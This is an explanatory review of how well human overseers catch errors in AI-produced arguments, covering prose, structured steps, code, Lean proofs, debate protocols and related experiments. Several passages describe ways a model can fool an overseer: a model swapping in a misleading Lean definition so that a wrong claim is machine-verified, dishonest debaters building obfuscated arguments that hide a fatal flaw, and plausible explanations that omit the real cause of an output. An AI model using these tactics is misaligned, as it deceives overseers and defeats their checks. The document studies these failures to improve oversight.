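# Formal and Informal Arguments in Human Oversight of AI: Which Lets People Catch More Errors

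## Forms of argument and how error-catching is measured

In human oversight of AI, people watch what an AI system does and step in when something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task. Oversight can reduce these risks through error detection, in which someone notices that an output is inadequate and decides whether to override it. How well people do this depends partly on what the system gives them to inspect. For a hard question, the system often gives them an argument, which may be a few paragraphs of prose, a list of steps, a program or a computer-checked proof. The overseer is the person who decides whether to accept the answer or the argument.

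An overseer who can easily solve a problem alone has little need of an argument, because it is quicker to compare their own answer with the AI's. Arguments matter on tasks the overseer could not do or check unaided, and methods for supervising AI systems on such tasks are called scalable oversight. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, increasingly give people arguments they could not have produced themselves. Reading such an argument is not enough to tell whether to accept its conclusion. It also does not reliably show how the model reached its answer, because a model can give a plausible explanation that omits what actually drove the output. The overseer therefore has to judge the argument on its merits, and in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues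 (2023) expect this to get harder as models improve and their mistakes become subtler.

### From prose to machine-checked proof

An informal argument is reasoning in ordinary language, and only a reader can judge whether one sentence supports the next. A formal argument uses a language with exact rules, so a machine can in principle check each step. Structured arguments lie in between. They show how steps depend on one another, through numbering, a diagram of boxes and arrows, or pseudo-code (a program-like outline that no computer runs), but no machine checks them. The same reasoning can appear in several of these forms. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turned models' step-by-step solutions to math problems into interactive steps, a program-like display and a graph.

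In *How to Write a Proof*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport describes getting lost in the details of nontrivial proofs written in the usual mixture of prose and formulas. The remedy was a hierarchy of numbered steps, each with its own proof one level down. After twenty years of using this method, Lamport wrote in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011) that it makes false things harder to prove. This is one author's experience of writing proofs, and readers may benefit less. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) quotes a referee of one of Lamport's structured proofs who would have preferred informal sketches of the crucial ideas. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) recommends structured proofs to help writers avoid errors, but says they don't guarantee correctness.

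Code is formal in the sense that a programming language has exact rules that a computer follows. Running a program shows what it computes, but not whether that is what people wanted. Checking this formally requires a specification, a formal statement of what a program or system must do.

A formal derivation spells out every inference in a logical language, which can make it very hard to read. Trinity College Dublin's *Formal vs informal proof* gives a formal proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof takes about forty lines in the language of the proof checker Metamath, and the paper warns that readers may struggle even to identify what it proves. The last line states only that a set S is the same size as the set of natural numbers, so readers have to go back to the first line to learn that S is the set of primes.

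Someone who receives such a derivation on paper still has to check it by hand. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that does this checking. People or AI systems write proofs in it, and a small trusted component called the kernel accepts or rejects them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that, in everyday use, a pair of blue check marks beside the theorem shows that its proof was accepted.

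### One error in several forms

Suppose a car drives out at 60 km/h and returns along the same road at 30 km/h, and a model gives the average speed for the whole trip as 45 km/h. The right answer is 40. If the road is 120 km long, the car takes two hours to go out and four to come back, so it covers 240 km in six hours. The length of the road makes no difference, because for any one-way distance $d$

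$$\frac{2d}{d/60 + d/30} = \frac{2}{1/60 + 1/30} = 40.$$

The midpoint of the two speeds would be correct if the car spent equal time at each, but it spends twice as long at the slower one. Textbooks often use this mistake to warn about averages. In *Fair means or foul?* (2016), a cyclist rides out at 20 mph and back at 10. The casual answer for the average speed is 15 mph, but the correct one is 13.3.

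In fluent prose the model's argument might read:

> The car covers the same road in both directions, so both legs count equally. The average speed is therefore midway between 60 and 30, which is 45 km/h.

This sounds reasonable because the two legs are equal in distance, and the phrase "counts for more" makes it seem to follow that they have equal weight in the average. A reader can follow both sentences without asking what the phrase means, and may come away with an illusion of explanatory depth, the common feeling of understanding something that lasts until one tries to explain it.

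As numbered steps, the same argument looks like this:

1. The car drives out at 60 km/h.
2. It drives back at 30 km/h.
3. The two legs are equally long.
4. The two speeds therefore have equal weight in the average (from 3).
5. The average speed is (60 + 30) / 2 = 45 km/h (from 1, 2 and 4).

The bad inference now has its own line, so the overseer can check whether step 4 follows from step 3. In an argument map, it would be the arrow between the boxes for those two steps. But this only works if the model writes the step down. Without lines 3 and 4, the list looks tidier and the false assumption is hidden. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that missing premises are harder to spot than inconsistencies or fabrications, both for human readers and for models acting as checkers.

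In code the argument shrinks to one line:

```python
average_speed = (60 + 30) / 2    # 45.0
```

The program runs without an error message, and its arithmetic is correct. An overseer who remembers that average speed is distance divided by time will notice that the line includes neither distance nor time. An overseer who does not remember this learns nothing from running the program. The program also omits the model's reason for choosing the formula, which was at least partly indicated in the prose.

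A formal version in Lean needs a definition as well as a claim:

```lean
def averageSpeed (d v w : ℚ) : ℚ := (d + d) / (d / v + d / w)

theorem trip : averageSpeed 120 60 30 = 45 := by
  norm_num [averageSpeed]
```

The first line defines average speed as total distance over total time, for a trip of length d out at speed v and back at speed w (the symbol ℚ stands for the rational numbers). The theorem is the model's claim, and the last line asks Lean to prove it by calculation. The attempt fails, because the left-hand side comes to 40. But suppose the model had supplied a different definition:

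```lean
def averageSpeed (d v w : ℚ) : ℚ := (v + w) / 2
```

The theorem reads exactly as before, and now Lean accepts it. The kernel's check is correct, since the mean of 60 and 30 is 45. But the statement it checked is about the midpoint of two numbers, under a name that makes it look like a statement about the trip.

### The overseer's two jobs

The two Lean files separate two tasks that are easy to confuse. The overseer needs to check whether the steps follow and whether they lead to the intended claim. A reader of prose has to do both and may not notice that they are separate tasks. A proof assistant can check the steps, but a person still has to check what the claim means. The Lean Language Reference states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone had in mind. Formalization means translating an informal claim or proof into a formal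 language, and a formal statement is faithful if it means what the informal claim meant.

Faithfulness can fail in ways that a quick look will not reveal. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who believe they have proved something, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, although it means something else. Someone can also override Lean's standard definition of the natural numbers and then prove a theorem that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The car example is a small case of the same failure. Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, contains statements of several famous theorems and conjectures that its maintainers have checked. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, the checklist requires a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. Many overseers will not be Lean experts, so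 they may need outside help to check the statement even when the machine has fully checked the proof.

The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. For this category it recommends a tool named comparator, which offers a partial defense. Someone trustworthy, such as the overseer, first writes a file stating the theorem and the definitions it uses, and the tool then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem. If the overseer's file defines average speed as distance over time, the model cannot substitute the midpoint undetected. The check still depends on the file being right, and the manual lists human error in that file among the remaining risks.

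Software specifications have the same problem. A large project in 2009 set out to prove that the L4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, met its specification. According to Trinity College Dublin, the work exposed many unsuspected bugs, some in the program and others in the specification, which left assumptions unstated.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that the machine saves a great deal of work, because checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. The example is Fermat's Last Theorem, a favorable case because its statement is very short and its proof is very long. Miranda also warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof at all. The machine saves little in the car example, where the definition is about as long as the whole argument and contains the error, so an overseer who has vetted the definition has already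 done nearly all the work. The saving should be largest where a long argument supports a short claim made of familiar concepts.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and accuracy

To compare forms of argument, researchers need to measure how well overseers judge them. The catch rate is the share of flawed arguments that the overseer rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of sound arguments that the overseer rejects. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the two, and it can mislead badly. Take 100 arguments of which 20 are flawed:

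| Overseer | Flawed arguments rejected | Sound arguments rejected | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Checks, with some success | 15 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 85% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Rejects everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The overseer who checks the arguments is only five percentage points more accurate than one who accepts everything without reading it. This comparison also depends on the base rate, the share of arguments that are flawed. If only 5 in 100 were flawed, accepting everything would score 95%, while the checking overseer, with the same catch rate and false alarm rate, would score about 87%. Only about a quarter of the arguments that overseer rejected would be flawed, compared with 60% in the original batch.

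The catch rate is no better on its own, since rejecting everything achieves a perfect one. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it, a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". A standard way of handling the two rates together is signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose for studying oversight. It separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. With $H$ for the catch rate and $F$ for the false alarm rate, the usual formulas are

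$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a higher $c$ means more reluctance to reject. (Rates of exactly 0 or 100% give infinite values, which researchers avoid by adding half to each count.)

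The overseer who caught 15 of 20 has a $d'$ of about 1.82 and a $c$ of about 0.24. A more suspicious overseer with a catch rate of 87.5% and a false alarm rate of 25% has the same $d'$ but a $c$ of about −0.24, and so catches more errors without being any better at telling good arguments from bad. This overseer's accuracy on the original batch would be 77.5%, which is worse than accepting everything. A form of argument could likewise raise the catch rate only by making people more suspicious, and this would look like an improvement in a study that reported only the catch rate.

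Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, observed a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them with simulated AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people who worked without AI, and the estimated shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. The result shows that two displays can lead to similar accuracy but different mistakes, though it does not directly measure how well people catch flawed arguments, because the task was a word puzzle and a "hit" meant finding a theme.

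Studies define "false positive" differently, which makes their figures easy to misread. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, it means a judge's endorsement of a wrong answer, which is a missed error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, it means an objection to sound reasoning, which is a false alarm. Which mistake matters more depends on what the verdict is for. Elasky and colleagues argue that when verdicts are used to train a model, endorsing a wrong answer does more harm because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

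### Debate and consultancy

Much of the research on scalable oversight uses one of two set-ups. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the flaws in the other's case, so the method should favor the truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Consultancy is the comparison condition, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can usually question it. Michael and colleagues introduced it using human experts in place of AI systems, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that making a model defend an answer it would not have given can make consultancy look artificially weak, and they use an open version in which the model argues for its own answer.

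Accuracy means different things in consultancy and debate. A judge in a consultancy can make two mistakes, believing a consultant who is wrong or rejecting one who is right. In a debate between one right and one wrong answer, every bad verdict accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one, so 80% accuracy means a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. In a consultancy with equal numbers of right and wrong consultants, a judge can also reach 80% by catching only 60% of the wrong ones and never rejecting a right one.

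## What theory says about checking a stronger reasoner

In both debate and consultancy, a judge assesses arguments that the judge could not have written. Theoretical computer scientists have studied a precise version of this problem since 1985. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks the prover questions, usually chosen at random so that the prover cannot prepare, and then accepts or rejects the claim.

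Such a protocol can fail in two ways. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) calls it a completeness error when the verifier rejects an honest proof of a true claim, and a soundness error when the verifier accepts a false claim. These correspond to a false alarm and a missed flaw. But the catch rate in an experiment is an average over the arguments the participants saw, while a soundness bound has to hold for every false claim and every strategy the prover might use. The bound can be very small when the verifier is a program. Six families of protocol in that paper have a soundness error below $2^{-23}$, about one in eight million.

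### What random checks can catch

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model outputs a conference schedule along with the claim that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel do not overlap. The organizer then picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. If the keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:15, the check of that requirement fails whatever entries the model gives.

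Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. A random check misses the conflict with probability 19/20, so $k$ independent checks all miss it with probability $0.95^k$. This is 36% after 20 checks and about 5% after 60. The organizer would do better to check each requirement once, which takes 20 checks and is certain to find the conflict. With one broken requirement among 100, it takes 299 random checks to bring the risk of a miss below 5%, compared with 100 to go through the whole list. Random checks save work only when a false claim would fail a large share of the possible checks.

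Freivalds' check has this property. It tests whether a matrix $C$ (a grid of numbers) is the product of two others, $A$ and $B$, without multiplying $A$ by $B$. Once the model has committed itself to $C$, the verifier picks a random vector $t$ of zeros and ones, computes $Bt$, multiplies the result by $A$ and compares this with $Ct$. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix}.$$

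The last entry of $C$ is 13 but should be 12. With $t=(1,0)$, $A(Bt)$ and $Ct$ are both $(4,10)$, so the check misses the error. With $t=(0,1)$, $A(Bt)$ is $(6,12)$ but $Ct$ is $(6,13)$. The check catches the error whenever the second coordinate of $t$ is 1, which happens half the time.

In general, if $C$ is wrong, then $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry, say in row $j$ and column $k$. With the other coordinates of $t$ held fixed, switching the $k$-th from 0 to 1 changes the $j$-th entry of $Dt$ by $D_{jk}$, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and five independent rounds with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. For two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, five rounds take about 30 million additions and multiplications, compared with 2 billion for schoolbook multiplication.

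Both examples depend on a claim with exact rules. The organizer can list everything that "no conflicts" requires, and algebra guarantees that an error anywhere in $C$ shows up in at least half of the possible checks. A typical prose argument has no such list of requirements, so an overseer who questions a chatbot and gets good answers can't tell how likely the questioning was to expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues let the verifier ask for clarification but don't count the answers as evidence.

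### When the verifier is a person

Classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption. Their model needs two error bounds for each round. The number $q$ is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, which is 0.95 for the schedule and 0.5 for Freivalds' check. The number $c$ is a lower limit on the chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case every botched check passes, so a false claim passes a round with probability at most

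$$\bar q = 1 - c\,(1-q).$$

The verifier starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by $1/\bar q$ after each passed check. The verifier rejects the claim if a check fails or the rounds run out, and accepts it once the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. For a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is 20. Someone who carries out Freivalds' check correctly 98% of the time has a $\bar q$ of 0.51. Their score is about 15 after four passes and about 29 after five, so they accept after five.

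Under the paper's soundness theorem, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, however the model adapts its answers. The completeness theorem covers true claims and depends on the model's cooperation. If enough evidence can accumulate in the available rounds, the chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all rounds, of the probability that the model answers adequately and the probability that the person checks correctly. For the person above, with a model that always answers adequately, this lower bound is $0.98^5$, or about 90%.

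Every extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected, so a review can be too long as well as too short. For a schedule with 100 requirements, a reviewer who checks correctly 90% of the time needs 332 passes to reach the threshold, and by then the theorem's guarantee for a sound schedule is practically zero.

The same trade-off decides whether a review is worth splitting into parts. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two 20 by 20 matrices in full with running five Freivalds checks for the same total effort. The full multiplication exposes any error if the person does it correctly. In their model, the chance of this is 93.8%, so the person could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, above the 5% target. With the five checks, this limit falls to 3.3%, and the person accepts a right product at least 91.1% of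 the time, which meets the 90% target. Four checks would be too few and six too many. Splitting helps only if each small check is enough easier than the large one to make up for the reduced effort spent on it and the extra chances of a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues chose illustrative figures for the effort and mental load of a hypothetical person in this comparison. The full multiplication would also meet both targets if its assumed load were halved. The paper's simulations had no human participants. A second language model acted as the verifier, in a set-up from *Trust but Verify* (2026), and it did not use the theorems' acceptance rule.

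The results varied with the difficulty of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 7 of 47 wrong initial answers unchanged (15%) and 101 of 151 right ones (67%). On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. *Trust but Verify* warns that a model verifying near the limit of its own competence may both accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

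### The cost of many steps

Numbered steps give an overseer more chances to find a flaw, but also more chances to object to a sound step. Suppose an overseer wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently each time, and rejects any argument that contains a step they object to. The overseer then accepts a sound 100-step argument with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%.

If an overseer wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and spots a flawed step 80% of the time, an argument with one flawed step among 100 survives with probability $0.2 \times 0.98^{99}$, or less than 3%. The resulting catch rate of 97% would look excellent, but the overseer would also reject 87% of sound arguments of the same length.

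To accept 90% of sound 100-step arguments, the overseer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per step. If the overseer reads each step twice, independently, and objects only when both readings find fault, the false alarm rate per step falls to 0.04% and 96% of sound arguments are accepted, but the chance of spotting a flawed step falls from 80% to 64%. In practice, an overseer's mistakes also tend to cluster. Someone who misunderstands a definition may object to ten steps in one argument and none in the next, in which case more than 13% of sound arguments would be accepted. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and others (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

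A proof assistant avoids this cost, because the kernel applies the same exact rules to the ten-thousandth step as to the first.

### Debate as a way to skip most steps

Debate is meant to provide a similar saving without a formal language. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a protocol in which two debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information.

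For example, suppose one debater announces the result of a million-step calculation and the other disputes it. The first debater states the intermediate result at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with the disputed half until, after 20 rounds, a single step remains. The judge has to check only that step.

An argument in ordinary language can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one debater writes a large change to a program and the other claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. The debaters then argue about a library that the function calls, and then about which version of the library is running. The judge can look up the version without understanding the program.

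Irving and colleagues showed that, with optimal play, such debates let a judge decide any problem in PSPACE, while the judge's own work grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

A classical theorem shows that a single prover can cover the same problems as debate, but only for computations with an exact mathematical description. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this result does not carry over when the computation must consult a human's judgment or an outside database. This led researchers to add a second prover. Debate can therefore cover arguments whose last steps only a person can judge, as most informal arguments require. But in 2018 the theory was much more developed than the evidence.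 *AI safety via debate* reports only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits and acknowledges that the PSPACE result leaves out many important considerations.

The method of halving works only if the honest debater knows which half is wrong, and a real debater, with limited computing power, may not know.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates about physics problems in which people played the debaters and judges. The researchers chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would be hard for them. Dishonest debaters could be evasive, or make ambiguous statements and settle on a convenient meaning later. To counter this, the researchers required debaters to list their claims and objections explicitly, and used cross-examination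 to hold them to what they had said earlier.

Under these rules, a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was wrong without knowing which step contained the error. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, every physics question they had been studying allowed such an obfuscated argument.

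Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when they wrote in 2020. An honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number is not prime, without finding its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. At least one of these claims must be wrong, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof has a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this case to defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different, but they saw no such obvious difference in the physics arguments.

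They also give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater can then split each assertion again with a new statement. For A, the debater picks B and asserts "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". Splitting "A implies F" in the same way gives four assertions in total. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 assertions, and only one is false.

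Exact notation alone therefore gives no protection, because the 1,024 assertions do imply F. A proof assistant would confirm this implication, but it would not accept F itself without a proof of every assertion, and the false one has no proof.

A human judge has no comparable test. One debater says that a long argument is very probably free of errors, and the other says that it probably has one somewhere. Inspecting individual steps rarely settles the dispute, because almost every step is right even in an obfuscated argument. Honest arguments were long too. Two partial examples already had more than 20 claims each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim. An honest expert also could not always explain why an argument looked suspicious, because the suspicion might rest on experience with similar problems that no layperson could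 check.

Barnes and Christiano present example arguments instead of win rates, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Their examples give good reason to think that people can build such arguments, but don't measure how often judges would accept them. They also show that a structured argument can display every dependency and still hide its error.

They concluded that debate can support an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion fails only when many steps are flawed. Robustness helps because random checks are then likely to find a flaw in a wrong argument. If a single flaw among 1,000 steps ruins an argument, 100 random checks find it less than 10% of the time. If the conclusion fails only when at least 50 steps are flawed, 100 checks of a wrong argument find a flaw more than 99% of the time.

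### Protocols that try to avoid the problem

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced a protocol in which the honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. However, debaters have to write out the full argument in steps that a human could judge. In the software example, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The protocol therefore requires a complete argument that is short enough for the AI to write out. There may be no such argument if the AI reached its answer through something like an expert's intuition.

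Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, still zooms in but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. This repeats until the last round, where human judgment settles a small question. The prover gains points for correctly identifying errors in the estimates, with more points for larger errors.

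Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to pick one blindly and will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate is off by about 1 percentage point. Hiding the flaw gains the prover almost nothing, and the estimator has cast doubt on the whole argument without identifying the false subclaim.

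But an estimator could defeat some correct arguments the same way, by slightly doubting many subclaims at once. The guarantee for honest provers therefore assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works and a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed, most of the rest still find that it works. A mathematical proof lacks this stability because one false step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to supply machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the debate for less exact ones.

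The prover also has to know the answers to its own subclaims. When these conditions fail, the estimator can still win against incorrect arguments, but the protocol may also reject correct ones, which would raise the false alarm rate. Even then, the guarantee is an average over questions, so the verdict on any one question can be wrong.

An earlier preprint of this result defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the current coauthors found and fixed the error. The corrected version, dated July 2026, jokingly thanks the proof assistant Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

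Two papers from 2026 examine how much human attention such protocols need. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step whose result does not follow from its inputs. For a computation with a million elementary steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step is disputed and three more to check it. In general, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length can decide everything that efficient debates can decide.

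This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. An opponent with unlimited power can always find the bad step, so obfuscation cannot arise. The paper leaves open whether the result holds with more realistic debaters. Human error matters even with only 23 bits to read, since a judge who misread one bit in fifty would read all 23 correctly only about 63% of the time.

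Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and return to a single prover. Their verifier is a program that spot-checks a few of the human judgments on which a result depends. This works if changing a small fraction of those judgments would not alter the result. The number of spot checks then depends mainly on the size of that fraction, however many judgments the full task would take. They also give a protocol for cases where the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern (a low-degree polynomial). Some such condition is necessary because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no protocol of this type can work for every computation.

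Robustness is a demanding condition. Chen and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a long legal contract that is too expensive for a person to read in full each time a model needs feedback. But if one bad clause ruins the contract, a single wrong judgment out of thousands changes the verdict. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This guards against occasional mistakes, but to change the verdict, a dishonest prover would only need to lie about the answers for one clause, which are still a tiny fraction of the total. If one error can ruin an argument, the remaining options are to check every step or to find a test like Freivalds', in which a single error makes many checks fail.

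### Explanations as a means of checking

An overseer usually has no such protocol and receives only an answer with an explanation. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way through, the person must trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. Tracing the path can confirm the AI's answer but cannot refute it, because the maze may have another way through even if this path crosses a wall. The person also needs to know what a valid path is.

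On this view, an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the AI actually reached its answer, as long as the person can check it. A true account of the AI's calculation may consist of thousands of numbers that nobody could check.

Fok and Weld support the claim with 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. There was no such gain in 21 of the other 24. The remaining three did show a gain, but people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also achieved one. This pattern fits their claim but does not test it, because Fok and Weld classified the experiments themselves after the results were known, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

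They also show why the form of an explanation doesn't determine how much it helps the reader check an answer. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The reader can accept the answer after reading that sentence. Now suppose the AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The highlighting looks just as helpful, but the reader has to read the rest of the review to learn that the critic thought the film was terrible.

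## Experiments that show the same content in different forms

To test whether form matters, an experimenter has to give everyone the same argument with the same flaws, but show it to some people as prose and to others as a diagram, a program or a formula. If one group catches more flaws, the form should be the reason. In practice, a new form usually brings other changes, such as colors, buttons or shorter wording, and these can also affect the results.

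### School mathematics in four displays

Zhou and colleagues gave undergraduates at two US universities worked solutions to word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics. Each student received ten solutions, which had four to seven steps. With no time limit, the students judged whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it was wrong, named the faulty step. The researchers excluded four of the 129 students because their average time per question was under 20 seconds or over 400 seconds.

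Each student saw one of four forms, chosen at random. Plain prose was ordinary step-by-step text. Interactive prose broke this text into separate steps. The pseudo-code version turned each step into a program-like line, next to a panel that tracked the variables. The graph showed the quantities in boxes, with arrows to show which operations connected them. A language model built all four forms from a single tagged version of each solution so that the content would stay the same.

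| Form | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive prose | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Readers did significantly better with all three interactive forms than with plain prose, both on verdicts and on finding the faulty step. But their verdicts did not differ significantly among the three forms, so the gain can't be attributed to formality. Unlike plain prose, all three forms also put the problem and the solution side by side, summarized the problem, gave each variable its own color and let the reader move through the steps with buttons. Although it is still prose, interactive prose scored 7 percentage points higher than plain prose on verdicts and 13 points higher on finding the faulty step, compared with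 gains of 12 and 19 points for the graph.

The remaining five-point difference between interactive prose and the graph could be a real effect of form. With about 30 people per group and ten solutions each, the study could easily miss a difference of that size. To separate form from interactivity, researchers would also need to test a static graph and static pseudo-code, with the same colors and summaries in every version.

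Another problem is that nine of each person's ten solutions were wrong, one for each of nine types of error. Someone who answered "wrong" every time without reading would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups did. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced set would have needed 18 questions, which they thought would tire people out. Because each person saw only one correct solution, each form's false alarm rate rests on one judgment per person, or about 30 in all.

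The overall scores still limit what the catch rate could have been. The plain-prose group must have caught between about 71% of the wrong solutions, if it accepted every sound one, and about 82%, if it rejected every sound one. For the graph group, the range is 84% to 95%, so it caught more errors whatever the two groups' false alarm rates were. The ranges for the other two interactive forms overlap with the range for plain prose.

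The results for the faulty step are the study's best evidence that the interactive displays helped people find errors. The graph could have raised the catch rate by making people more suspicious, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a suspicious reader still has to pick the right step out of at least four.

However, Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for the verdicts, the faulty steps and the response times. Three different sets of measurements would almost never agree to two decimal places, so at least two of these figures are probably copying errors. The response-time figure is especially doubtful because no two forms differed significantly in response time. The conclusions about accuracy are based on the comparisons between pairs of forms, which have their own, different figures. The comparisons for interactive prose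 are only just significant (p = 0.047 for verdicts and 0.045 for the faulty step).

The participants could also have solved these problems themselves. The researchers argue that checking a solution is a different task from producing one, much as reviewing code differs from writing it. But a student who doubts a step in a grade-school problem can redo the calculation, which isn't an option for an overseer facing an argument beyond their own ability.

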